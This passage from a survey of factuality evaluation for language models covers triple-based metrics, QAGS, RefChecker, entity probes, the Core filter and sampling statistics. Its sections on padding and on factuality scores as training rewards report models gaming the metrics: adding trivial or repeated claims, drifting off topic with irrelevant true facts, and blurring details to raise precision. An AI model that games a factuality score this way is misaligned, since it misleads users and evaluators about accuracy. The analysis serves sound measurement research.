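Goodrich and colleagues dealt with this by comparing triples, such as (Brad Pitt, born in, 1963), instead of single names and dates. They extracted triples from a generated summary and from a reference text, the real opening of a Wikipedia article. Let *G′* be the summary's triples whose subject and relation also occur together in the reference, and *T′* the reference's triples whose subject and relation also occur together in the summary. Then

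$$\text{factual accuracy} = \frac{|T' \cap G'|}{|G'|}$$

If the reference is "Brad Pitt was born in 1963" and the summary is "Brad Pitt was born in 1961", the score is 0, but ROUGE-1, a standard measure that counts shared words, is 0.83.

The formula also selects claims. Suppose the reference says only that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, and the summary says that she was born in Warsaw in 1868 and studied in Vienna. The birthplace matches and the year doesn't, so the score is 50%. The claim about Vienna doesn't count because the reference doesn't mention her education, and adding ten more made-up claims like it wouldn't lower the score.

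The relations come from a fixed list based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. Without such a list, "Person was born in that town" and "That town is the birthplace of Person" produce different triples, which a program can't easily match. But the list covers only common types of fact, and Goodrich and colleagues warn that their extractor may mishandle "not", or "wife" used in place of "spouse".

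The measure was tested on 30 summaries about actors and 30 on random topics, which four people rated for accuracy. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the human ratings.

| Measure | Actors | Random topics |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) | 0.639 | 0.435 |
| Triples with any relation | 0.258 | 0.128 |
| Triples with listed relations | 0.645 | 0.314 |
| The same, after removing sentences without entities | 0.668 | 0.453 |

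Triples with listed relations worked much better for actors, whose biographies consist largely of facts such as birth dates and occupations. Removing sentences without entities helped on random topics, probably because the extractor handled those sentences badly. But 30 summaries per column are too few to distinguish the best triple measure from ROUGE-2.

The advantage of triples was clearer in a second test. Goodrich and colleagues swapped names, places and dates within the openings of Wikipedia articles, so that an ideal measure would have given an accuracy of about 31%. ROUGE-1 gave 97%, and triples with any relation gave 87%. The two versions that extracted triples with listed relations in a single pass were closer but still far too high, at 65% and 57%.

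### Questions and grammatical links

QAGS, the method of Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, needs no list of relations. It works in three steps, as the survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes:

1. A model writes questions whose answers are the names and key phrases in the summary.
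2. A second model answers these questions from the source document.
3. A program compares the two sets of answers and calculates a score from their similarity.

For the Curie answer, "1912" would lead to a question such as "When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?", and a reliable source would give 1911. The question supplies context that a bare date lacks, but it also presupposes that the rest of the sentence is true. If a summary said that Curie declined the prize in 1911, a model asked when she declined it might still find "1911" in the source, and the check would miss the error in "declined".

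Wang and colleagues report that QAGS agreed with human judgements substantially better than other automatic measures did. According to the survey, however, question-based methods such as QAGS require a lot of computation, so using a fixed rule to choose what to ask about doesn't guarantee that a method will need little.

Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, check verbs as well as names. A dependency parse links each word in a sentence to the word it modifies or completes. In "Curie declined the prize in 1911", one link marks Curie as the subject of "declined" and another marks the prize as its object. The rule keeps only certain types of link, and a model judges whether the source entails the relation each one expresses. According to the survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), this approach agreed better with human judgements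 in summarisation and paraphrasing, and it shows which part of a sentence is wrong.

A parse covers one sentence at a time, so it can't reveal a false connection between two sentences. Parsing errors are also a problem, as they were for the parser-based splitter that Wanner and colleagues tested. In *Fact Checking Machine Generated Text with Dependency Trees*, Estes, Vedula and colleagues apply parse-based rules to a more favourable case, shopping-style search and recommendation by chatbots. They assume a structured database to check against and text with a predictable form and style. Few open-ended answers meet both conditions. *ElementCheck* applies its rule to a graph rather than a parse.

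### RefChecker: triples for model answers

*RefChecker* (2024) applied triples, previously used for summaries, to the answers of language models. A model turns the answer into triples without a fixed list of relations, and a verifier compares each triple with reference texts. The label is "entailment" if the triple follows from the reference, "contradiction" if the reference conflicts with it, and "neutral" if the reference is not enough to decide. Unlike VeriScore, RefChecker separates inconclusive claims from contradicted ones.

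This method fixes only the format of a claim, and a language model still decides what to put in it. Details that don't fit can go into further triples. The Curie answer's statement about the chemistry prize might become (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Chemistry) and (Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, won in, 1912). The first is true and the second is false, so the answer again gets credit for the prize even though the year is wrong.

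*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025), which uses RefChecker, reports that RefChecker beat FActScore and other earlier methods by 6.8 to 26.1 points in agreement with human annotators. That comparison covers the whole system, including the verifier, so it doesn't show how much the triples contributed.

Liu and colleagues tested the format more directly when they developed TriQua. On ChatGPT biographies, RefChecker's scores were off by an average of 8.5 percentage points from the human ones, slightly better than VeriScore's 9.0. The format did much worse on 200 GPT-4 answers to LongFact prompts, which include abstract subjects. Two models judged whether the source text entailed each claim:

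| | Biographies | LongFact answers |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker, claims extracted | 3,253 | 5,198 |
| VeriScore, claims extracted | 3,567 | 10,686 |
| RefChecker, entailed by the source | 99.2–99.5% | 90.6–92.9% |
| VeriScore, entailed by the source | 99.1–99.6% | 95.7–97.0% |

RefChecker extracted only half as many claims as VeriScore from the LongFact answers. RefChecker's triples tend to be smaller than VeriScore's claims, so it should have extracted more of them. It probably lost a good deal of content, though Liu and colleagues didn't measure coverage. The entailment figures are firmer evidence that explanations don't fit well into a triple's three slots, since between 7% and 9% of the triples misstated the answer.

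### Entities, keywords or asking the model

An early study, *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Varshney, Yao and colleagues, 2023), compared rules with a model's own choice of what to check. Its system was designed to catch errors while GPT-3.5 was still writing. After each sentence, the system picked out the key concepts, checked them by web search and repaired the sentence if necessary. For a sentence about the baseball player Rick Mahler, the concepts were "Major League Baseball", "pitcher", "1953" and "Jupiter, Florida".

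They tried three ways to find such concepts. An entity recogniser missed many important ones, because a concept such as "pitcher" isn't a name. A keyword extractor also returned many insignificant phrases. They judged that asking GPT-3.5 to list the important concepts worked best, and it needed no separate tool. They based this judgement on examples and did not report each method's accuracy.

The figures they do give, now of historical interest, describe the system as a whole. Varshney and colleagues checked the first five sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote on each of 150 topics:

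- When the system checked every concept by web search, it caught 88% of the false ones, but only 58% of the concepts it flagged were really false.
- The repair step fixed 57.6% of the errors that the system had correctly detected.
- With detection and repair running during writing, the share of sentences with errors fell from 47.5% to 14.5%.

One result does bear on selection. The researchers used the probability of the model's least probable word to detect errors, and this was somewhat more reliable when they looked only at words within the chosen concepts. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher for a better detector, rose from 0.57 to 0.62.

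The full system then checks only the concepts the model was uncertain about. This is also a fixed rule, and a sensible one for finding errors to repair. But an error rate computed from these concepts would be too high, because uncertain concepts are false more often than the rest.

### Detecting false entities as the model writes

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, checked only entities, such as names and dates. They trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate whether each token it writes is part of an error. Training a probe requires labels on the exact words of the answer, and entities are suited to this because they have a clear beginning and end. Extracted claims are reworded, so they no longer line up with the answer's words, and they can't be extracted until the sentence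 is finished. Obeso and colleagues also argue that false claims typically contain an invented or misused entity. They built on *HalluEntity*, a dataset of 157 GPT-3.5 biographies with the false entities marked.

They made the labels in four steps:

1. Five open models, including Llama 3.3 70B, wrote long answers to prompts from LongFact and from LongFact++, a set ten times as large with added legal, biographical and citation-heavy prompts.
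2. Claude 4 Sonnet marked people, organisations, places, dates, events, quantities and citations, copying each one word for word.
3. Claude searched the web and labelled each item as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated.
4. A program discarded any item that it couldn't match to the original text, since Claude occasionally "found" items that weren't there.

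Claude was prompted to judge each item in context, so crediting a real person with someone else's work counts as an error. It was also prompted to overlook small technicalities, so it must still judge, to some extent, which errors matter.

To check the labels, a person labelled 50 items independently and agreed with Claude on 84%. The researchers also planted 904 errors in 100 reworded Wikipedia passages, and Claude caught 729 of them (80.6%). It wrongly flagged 15.8% of the items it marked in unchanged text.

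In this test, Claude missed 175 planted errors, all because it never selected the false detail. Whenever it marked an item that contained a planted error, it labelled the item correctly. The test doesn't show whether Claude skips false details more often than true ones, because Obeso and colleagues don't report how often it marked the same details before they were changed.

False alarms matter more when estimating an error rate. If 10% of the items in an answer are false and Claude selects true and false items equally often, labels with these error rates would put the share of false items at about 24%, because 15.8% of the true items would be labelled false.

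The best probes reached an AUC of 0.90 on Llama 3.3 70B's answers to LongFact prompts. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model continues the same text several times, reached 0.71. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported entities, the probes found about 70% of the hallucinated ones. These figures cover only the items that Claude marked, so missing a false statement that Claude didn't mark doesn't lower a probe's score.

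Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many errors are false relations between real things. For these, Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". Half the marked items were no longer than five tokens, but a tenth were longer than about 13. The labels therefore cover more than the word "entity" suggests, and what else they cover depends on Claude's judgement. The probes may cover even more, since they also detected wrong solutions to mathematics problems fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.87, although those solutions contain no entities to check.

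### The rule applied to the Curie answer

Suppose an evaluator checks every name, number and date in the Curie answer, including nationalities and prizes but not Marie Curie's own name.

| Sentence | Items selected | Content left out |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie, a remarkable scientist, was born in Warsaw in 1867. | Warsaw, 1867 | That she was a scientist |
| She discovered polonium and radium with her husband Pierre. | Pierre | Polonium, radium |
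| She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912. | Nobel Prize in Physics, 1903, Nobel Prize in Chemistry, 1912 | None |
| She is probably the most inspiring figure in French science. | French | None that evidence could settle |

The rule selects eight items, including the wrong date, so the error rate is 1 in 8, or 12.5%, compared with 17% for the list of six claims. The rule leaves out her two main discoveries because chemical elements aren't among the usual categories of named entity. If the answer had also credited her with discovering uranium instead of polonium, the rate would still be 12.5%.

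The rule would miss a false sentence such as "Handling radioactive material protected her from illness," when in fact radiation probably caused the illness that killed her. The sentence contains no name, number or date, so the rule would select nothing from it and the error rate would stay at 12.5%. If an extractor added it to the six claims, the error rate would rise to 2 in 7, or 29%. Replacing "her" with "Marie Curie" before applying the rule wouldn't help much. To select the sentence, the rule would have to count her name, and then it would select nearly every claim in the biography.

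A causal error can also go unchecked in a sentence full of names and numbers. In Chiang and Lee's example about Tokyo's population and Mount Fuji, the rule selects both places and the population figure, but not the false causal claim made with "because".

### Cheap, repeatable and easy to learn

A fixed rule has three advantages. The same version of an entity recogniser should mark the same items every time, whereas VeriScore's claim lists often change between runs. It also runs quickly on an ordinary computer, although the evaluator still has to pay to verify the items it selects. Anyone can read the rule and work out what it will miss, which is much harder with a language model's preferences. RefChecker and the labels of Obeso and colleagues lack part of this advantage, because a language model applies the rule.

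A comparison can be unfair even if the evaluator uses the same rule for every model. Suppose the rule selects claims that contain names or dates. If one model answers mostly with names and dates and another mostly with explanations, the evaluator checks most of the first answer and little of the second. The second model may then look more accurate because its errors are in the parts that nobody checks.

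The problem grows if developers train a model to score well under the rule. Suppose an answer has 40 claims, the rule selects the 20 that contain a name, number or date, and 5 claims in each half are false. The measured and true error rates are both 25%. If training then cuts the errors in the checked half from 5 to 1 and leaves the other half unchanged, the measured rate falls to 5%, but the true rate falls only to 15%. The model could also learn to replace a doubtful date with "some years later", which takes the claim out of the count without making it more accurate.

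A rule that selects only claims containing names, numbers or dates is easiest to defend for text where most errors are likely to involve them, such as short biographies, company profiles or lists of references. For medical explanations or historical arguments, it leaves out too much of what a reader relies on. An evaluator who still uses such a rule for these texts should have people check some of the skipped sentences from each model and report each model's error rate in those sentences next to its main score.

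## Filtering out trivial and repeated claims

A model can raise its factual precision by adding claims that are almost certain to pass, as well as by avoiding risky ones. Adding four easy claims, such as "Marie Curie was a scientist", raised the Curie answer's score from 83% to 90%. Four rewordings of "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" would have the same effect, and fourteen would raise the score to 95%.

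Listing every alternative helps less. If the answer gave both 1911 and 1912 for the chemistry prize, 6 of its 7 claims would be true, so it would score 86% instead of 83%. But a model that guessed between the two years would average 92%. Listing both guarantees one supported claim, which helps under measures such as F1@K that count supported claims.

*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a filter designed to counter all three tricks. An example in the paper's 2025 version shows how easy the tricks are. A model's ordinary biography of the footballer Adil Rami had a factual precision of 81.5%, but precision was 100% when the prompt asked for something obviously true about him, repeated in different words.

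### How Core selects claims

Core takes the list of claims from any extractor and passes a subset to the verifier. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if Core keeps claim *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *w<sub>i</sub>* be the claim's weight. Let *f<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the sentence that the claim came from entails it, and 0 otherwise. Core then solves this problem:

$$\max_{x}\ \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i f_i x_i \ \ge\ p \sum_i x_i \quad \text{and} \quad x_i + x_j \le 1 \ \text{ if claim } i \text{ entails claim } j \text{ or the reverse}$$

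The condition on pairs removes repetition, because Core can't keep two claims if one follows from the other. The condition with *p* limits the share of kept claims that the extractor invented. If *p* is 0.9, at least nine in ten of the kept claims must follow from the answer. The weights affect only which claims Core keeps, and every kept claim then counts equally, unlike under importance weights.

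To set the weights, the evaluator writes a list of "bleached" claims, which are true of almost any subject in the domain. The list for biographies has nine, including that the person exists, breathes, is famous and has some abilities. A claim *c* gets the weight

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid \text{bleached claims})$$

so a claim that is nearly certain for anyone gets a weight near zero, and a surprising one gets a high weight. A small language model estimates the probability. Since it works best on short texts, Core compares *c* with one bleached claim at a time and uses the lowest weight that results. It also subtracts a small constant, which makes the weight of a claim that follows from a bleached one negative, so Core drops it.

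### The Curie claims solved by hand

The table applies this to the ten claims from the Curie answer. The probabilities are invented, and the weights use base-2 logarithms.

| Claim | Probability | Weight | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Warsaw | 1/32 | 5 | Yes |
| Born in 1867 | 1/32 | 5 | Yes |
| Discovered polonium | 1/64 | 6 | Yes |
| Discovered radium | 1/64 | 6 | Yes |
| Won the physics prize in 1903 | 1/64 | 6 | Yes |
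| Won the chemistry prize in 1912 (false) | 1/64 | 6 | Yes |
| Was a scientist | 1/4 | 2 | Yes |
| Pierre was her husband | 1/32 | 5 | Yes |
| Won a physics prize | 1/16 | 4 | No |
| Won a chemistry prize | 1/16 | 4 | No |

The answer entails all ten claims, so the condition with *p* has no effect. Each claim that dates a prize entails the undated claim about the same prize, so Core can keep only one from each pair, and it keeps the one with more weight. The other six claims don't conflict with any others, so Core keeps eight claims, for a maximum total weight of 41. Seven of the eight are true, so precision falls from 90% to 87.5%. If all the prompts were about scientists, the evaluator could add "is a scientist" to the bleached list. Core would then keep seven claims, and the score would be 86%. The score wouldn't return to the 83% of the original six claims because Core would also keep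 the claim that Curie married Pierre, which is neither trivial nor a repetition.

The weights matter more than the small change in the score suggests. If every claim had the same weight, the chemistry prize claims with and without a date would tie. Core might then keep the vague true claim and drop the specific false one, giving a score of 8 out of 8. With ideal probabilities this can't happen, because a claim is never more probable than one it entails.

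The weights can also prevent an answer from getting credit for listing incompatible alternatives. Suppose an answer says that a coin lands both heads and tails, and the extractor lists the whole statement as well as its two halves. The whole statement is almost impossible, so it weighs more than the two halves together. Core keeps only the whole statement, and the score is 0 instead of 50%. This works only if the extractor outputs the combined statement, and an extractor that aims for atomic claims usually won't.

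### The original experiment

Jiang and colleagues tested Core on Mistral 7B and GPT-2, so their figures are now dated. They wrote a few trivial and repetitive biographies by hand, had Mistral produce more in the same style, and trained both models on the results. The table shows the scores for the biographies the trained models wrote.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
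| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the filter, GPT-2, which has very little factual knowledge, scored 28 points higher than an ordinary Mistral biography. Repetition did not raise GPT-2's score, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact before it can repeat it.

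In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. Fewer than ten of these sentences were enough to raise a damaged biography's FActScore above the original's, but the damaged biographies never scored higher than the originals when Core was used.

Core discards most statements that are true but trivial, such as "Adil Rami has life", and scores the claims that are left, which it has chosen partly for being improbable. One minus a Core score is therefore not an error rate for the whole answer. The trivial text's score of 36.2%, for example, doesn't mean that 64% of that text was false. An evaluator should also report how many claims remained after filtering.

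A strict filter may also leave nothing to check. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) warns that its field's usual convention of treating an empty list of claims as fully factual inflates scores when filtering is aggressive. Scoring an empty list as zero has an equally large effect in the other direction. In tests by Amatya and colleagues, one model answered general questions in about one word each, and VeriScore often found no claim to extract. The model's precision was 10.1% when empty lists were counted as zero and 78.1% when they were excluded.

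### Dependence on the entailment models

Core relies on small trained models to decide whether one claim entails another. If the model misses that the dated chemistry prize claim entails the undated one, Core keeps both, and the Curie answer scores 8 of 9, or 89%. Finding an entailment that doesn't exist can distort the score more. If the model wrongly decides that the two dated prize claims entail each other, Core can keep the physics prize and replace the wrong chemistry date with the undated claim. This selection has the same total weight as one that keeps the error, but it scores 100%.

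Jiang and colleagues tried three entailment models and found that the resulting scores correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. That is reassuring for ordinary text, but they didn't compare the models on text written to exploit them. They also had no human judgements of which claims were trivial or repeated. Their evidence is that the scores move in the right direction when the text gets worse.

### Factuality scores as training rewards

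Padding an answer with trivial or repeated claims becomes a practical problem when developers use a factuality score as a training reward, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, even if it makes the answers worse.

*FactAlign* labels an answer as good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and a sentence as good only if evidence supports every claim in it. The model trains on these labels for three rounds, with new answers each round. For Gemma 2B, this doubled the number of claims per answer, from 67 to 135, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. For Llama 3 8B, most of the gain came from precision, which rose from 71.9% to 78.5%. The labels can't separate useful claims from filler, but mixing in general training data seems to have limited the filler, since models trained without it often repeated themselves.

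Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, scored each answer the model wrote during training and used the score as a reward. They describe two shortcuts to a high score. The model can write less, because one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty. If the scoring also rewards detail, the model can write about something else. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version called him an immigration attorney, explained that it had few details, and then stated many correct facts about immigration law.

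Their reward therefore has three terms. If VeriScore extracts *T* claims from an answer and finds support for *F* of them,

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

where *B* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The terms stand for precision, detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The table shows averages over six benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

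| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the best precision and the second-highest number of supported claims had the lowest win rate when GPT-4o judged the answers. Chen and colleagues found that it had added general statements that had little to do with the question. Including the relevance term lowered precision by a few points but brought the win rate back above 50%, so they chose precision and relevance for their main model.

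Training on precision alone did not shorten the answers, although shortening them was the first shortcut Chen and colleagues described. The likely reason is that their reward divides the number of true claims by the total number of claims plus 1. They added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but as Amatya and colleagues point out, it also rewards length. An answer with one claim, which is true, earns 0.5, and an answer with nine claims, all true, earns 0.9.

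The same term lets an answer raise its score by padding. The six Curie claims score 5/7, or 0.71. Adding twenty true statements about radioactivity would raise this to 25/27, or 0.93. With μ at 0.1, losing the relevance bonus would lower the score by only 0.1, so the padded answer would still score higher.

Amatya and colleagues found answers like this when they retrained the model in October 2026. In a run without the relevance term, the model generated a disclaimer that it had no knowledge of the garden designer Diego Suarez, followed by an explanation of what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. In biographies, the reward rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims, even with the relevance term.

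That shows how the reward could go wrong, but not that it made this model worse. Such claims appeared in 36% of the retrained model's biographies, and at least as often in biographies from the other methods that produced long answers. The retraining used only a tenth of the original number of steps, and precision on biographies rose by one point, compared with 21 in the original study, so the result is weak evidence about full training. The original study used VeriScore for both the reward and the final test, though with different underlying models, and had no human check.

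### Other rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reward of 1 if evidence supports everything in the answer and 0 if it doesn't, so padding an answer with true claims can't make up for a false one. But each extra claim might be unsupported, so this reward favours short answers and refusals, and a penalty for moving too far from the original model has to limit that tendency. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead scores answers against a checklist of facts prepared in advance, with a separate penalty for excessive length. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the binary reward and Chen and colleagues' reward as its two standard baselines.

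A checklist doesn't prevent padding if the reward counts only what the answer covers. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to cover checklists of points that a good medical answer should contain. Coverage rose, but the answers grew longer and less accurate, and GPT-5.4 preferred them to the untrained model's answers only 10.6% of the time. The researchers then added a precision term that counts a sentence only if it is both correct and necessary. The new model covered about as many points and won 68.0% of the comparisons.

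Their test of necessity handles repetition differently from Core. Each point on the checklist is worth one credit, split equally among the sentences that address it. If three sentences all say that Curie discovered polonium, each gets a third. A language model sets the minimum credit a sentence needs to count as necessary. If the minimum is 0.5, none of the three counts, whereas Core would keep one. This is harsh as a measurement, but it strongly discourages repetition when used to train a model.

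### Caution or evasion

Core does little to lower the score of an answer that is vague throughout. If the Curie answer stated only that she won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, without the year, Core would keep that claim, because there would be no claim with more detail to select instead and no bleached claim would entail it. The score for the six claims would rise from 83% to 100%.

Leaving out the year may still be the right choice. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) recommends making uncertain claims less specific instead of deleting them. It cites Google's chatbot Bard, which wrongly said at its launch that the James Webb telescope (JWST) took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. "JWST has taken pictures of exoplanets" would have been true and still useful.

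Their method, *Selective Abstraction*, works on a finished answer:

1. The model splits its answer into claims and states how confident it is in each.
2. For every claim below a chosen confidence threshold, it writes a series of less and less specific versions and rates its confidence in those too.
3. A program picks the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if there is none.
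4. The model combines the selected claims into a new text.

Making a claim less specific is honest caution when the model doesn't know the detail, but it inflates the score when the model would have got the detail right and loses nothing by leaving it out. Both cases can produce the same sentence, so factual precision doesn't distinguish them. An evaluator could ask the model several times for the missing detail, such as a year. If the model nearly always gets it right, the vague answer left out something the reader could have had.

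Goren and colleagues also measure how much information a vaguer claim loses. They ask how far a claim narrows down the possible subjects. If *E* is the set of all subjects of the same type and *E<sub>c</sub>* is the set for which the claim would be true, the information in claim *c* is

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log |E_c|}{\log |E|}$$

The numbers come from Wikidata, which listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. "X is a person" scores 0 because it is true of everyone in the set. Coverage is the total information in the revised answer, after removing duplicates, divided by the total in the original.

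In the Curie example, the claim that she won the chemistry prize in 1912 scores 0.96 because it would fit two people, Victor Grignard and Paul Sabatier. Without the year, the claim scores 0.68 because about 200 people have won the prize. Removing the year raises factual precision by 17 points and reduces the information in that claim by about 30%. The formula does not depend on whether a claim is true, so it counts the removal of this false detail as lost information. Lower coverage is a real loss to the reader only where the original was right.

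This measure is much harder to inflate than a count of claims. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) measures informativeness as the number of claims in an answer, correct or not. Padding the answer would raise that number, and removing the year of the chemistry prize would leave it unchanged.

Goren and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on FActScore biographies and LongFact questions. They varied the confidence threshold and plotted the share of unsupported claims against coverage. With their method, the area under this curve, where smaller is better, was 21% smaller on biographies and 13% smaller on LongFact than when they deleted uncertain claims. Language models and people generally preferred the revised answers to the originals, though the strength of this preference depended on which model wrote the answers.

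The information measure relies on Wikidata, which covers famous people far better than obscure ones. It is also less clear what set of subjects a claim about a cause or a medical treatment should narrow down. The method also depends on the model's confidence. If a model assigns high confidence to the false claim that Curie won the chemistry prize in 1912, it will keep the year.

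## Checking fewer claims: sampling, one-pass models and whole sentences

Checking every claim in a long answer is slow. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, count about 60 steps when VeriScore handles an answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims: 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 web searches and 23 calls to verify the claims. That takes roughly 100 seconds. At that rate, checking 1,000 answers from each of ten models, one after another, would take more than eleven days.

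An evaluator can save time by checking a random sample of the claims, having one model extract and verify claims in a single pass, searching for evidence only on doubtful claims, or checking whole sentences. Each method affects which errors the evaluator can find.

### How HalluHard draws its sample

Fan and colleagues use random sampling in HalluHard, which covers legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding. A second language model reads each answer and asks a follow-up question, twice, so every conversation contains three answers. For the three subjects other than coding, the number of claims shrinks in three steps:

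1. The researchers use 100 of the 250 opening questions in each subject, which gives 300 answers per model.
2. An extractor lists the claims that carry a reference. For legal answers, it needs both a cited authority and a statement of what that authority holds. It skips cases that the answer only names, citations that it can't match to a statement, and expressions of uncertainty.
3. A program draws five claims at random from each answer, or takes all of them if there are fewer. The judge therefore checks at most 1,500 claims per model and subject.

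Only the third step is random. The second step keeps only statements that have a reference, so a false statement without one can never be sampled.

A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited work doesn't exist as described, or if it doesn't fully support the claim. The judge searches for up to five rounds and can read full texts, including PDFs, whereas SAFE uses only the snippets that Google returns. Two annotators spent around ten hours checking about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The table shows how often each automatic judge matched their shared verdicts.

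| Compared | Does the reference exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The two annotators with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The judge beat SAFE on the second question by about seven claims, so its lead is encouraging but not firmly established. Many of the disagreements were about how strictly to judge claims. For example, the judge rejected a claim about a psychology book because the book didn't contain the sample classroom questions that the answer had added, while the OpenAI model accepted the questions as illustrations.

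### The main results

The newest models in the study came out in December 2025. The table shows some of the hallucination rates.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
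| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |

The last column mixes the share of claims that are false, used for the first three subjects, with the share of answers that have at least one error, used for coding. Without coding, Opus 4.5 with web search averages 30.6% and GPT-5.2 with web search averages 45.7%, so the gap between them grows from 8 points to 15.

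Web search eliminated most invented references. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Misreported content was harder to fix. Even with search, the cited work didn't support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims. Fan and colleagues think one reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found.

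### How precise is a sample of 1,500 claims?

Fan and colleagues call this number of claims enough for "a reliable and statistically meaningful estimate". The usual way to test such a statement is to calculate the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true value. If *p* is the error rate, *n* the number of claims checked, *m* the number drawn from each answer, and ρ the correlation between claims from the same answer, then

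$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

With a rate of 30% and 1,500 independent claims, the standard error is 1.2 points. But claims from one answer are rarely independent. For example, a model that misunderstands a court case will probably make several mistakes about it. If the correlation is 0.2, an invented but plausible value, the term in brackets equals 1.8 and the standard error rises to 1.6 points. The 1,500 claims then give about as much precision as 830 independent ones.

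The formula also shows why it is better to take a few claims from many answers than many claims from a few answers. All three rows below have 1,500 claims, a rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.2.

| Answers | Claims from each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1 | 1.2 points |
| 300 | 5 | 1.6 points |
| 60 | 25 | 2.8 points |

Taking one claim per answer is most precise but requires the most computation, because the tested model has to write five times as many answers as in HalluHard and the extractor has to process them all.

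HalluHard has a second layer of grouping because its answers come from conversations. Fan and colleagues found that 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. If claims from different answers in one conversation have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error grows to about 2.0 points. An evaluator can avoid guessing these correlations by drawing 100 conversations at random from the 100 available, with repeats allowed, recalculating the rate, and doing this many times. The spread of the resulting rates estimates the standard error, including the effect of both layers.

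Some of the published differences are too small to interpret. On legal questions, the rate for Opus 4.5 with web search is 2.6 points lower than for GPT-5.2 with web search. If each figure has a standard error of 1.6 points, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, so chance could easily explain it. The 23-point gap on research questions is far too large to explain that way. Fan and colleagues also ran GLM-4.7 at three temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, and its legal rates were 67.7%, 64.6% and 69.4%. They conclude that temperature hardly matters, and noise of the size assumed above is enough to explain the variation.

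The judge's mistakes may be a bigger problem than sampling. Its verdict on whether a source supported a claim differed from the annotators' in 12% of cases. If most of these disagreements went in one direction, the measured rate could be off by several percentage points, and checking more claims wouldn't correct it.

### An average over answers or over claims

Drawing the same number of claims from every answer gives each answer equal weight, as FActScore does. Suppose one answer has 10 claims, 1 of them false, and another has 50 claims, 20 of them false. The average of their error rates is 25%, but 35% of all the claims (21 of 60) are false. Sampling five random claims from each answer estimates the 25%, because an average of 2.5 of the ten sampled claims will be false.

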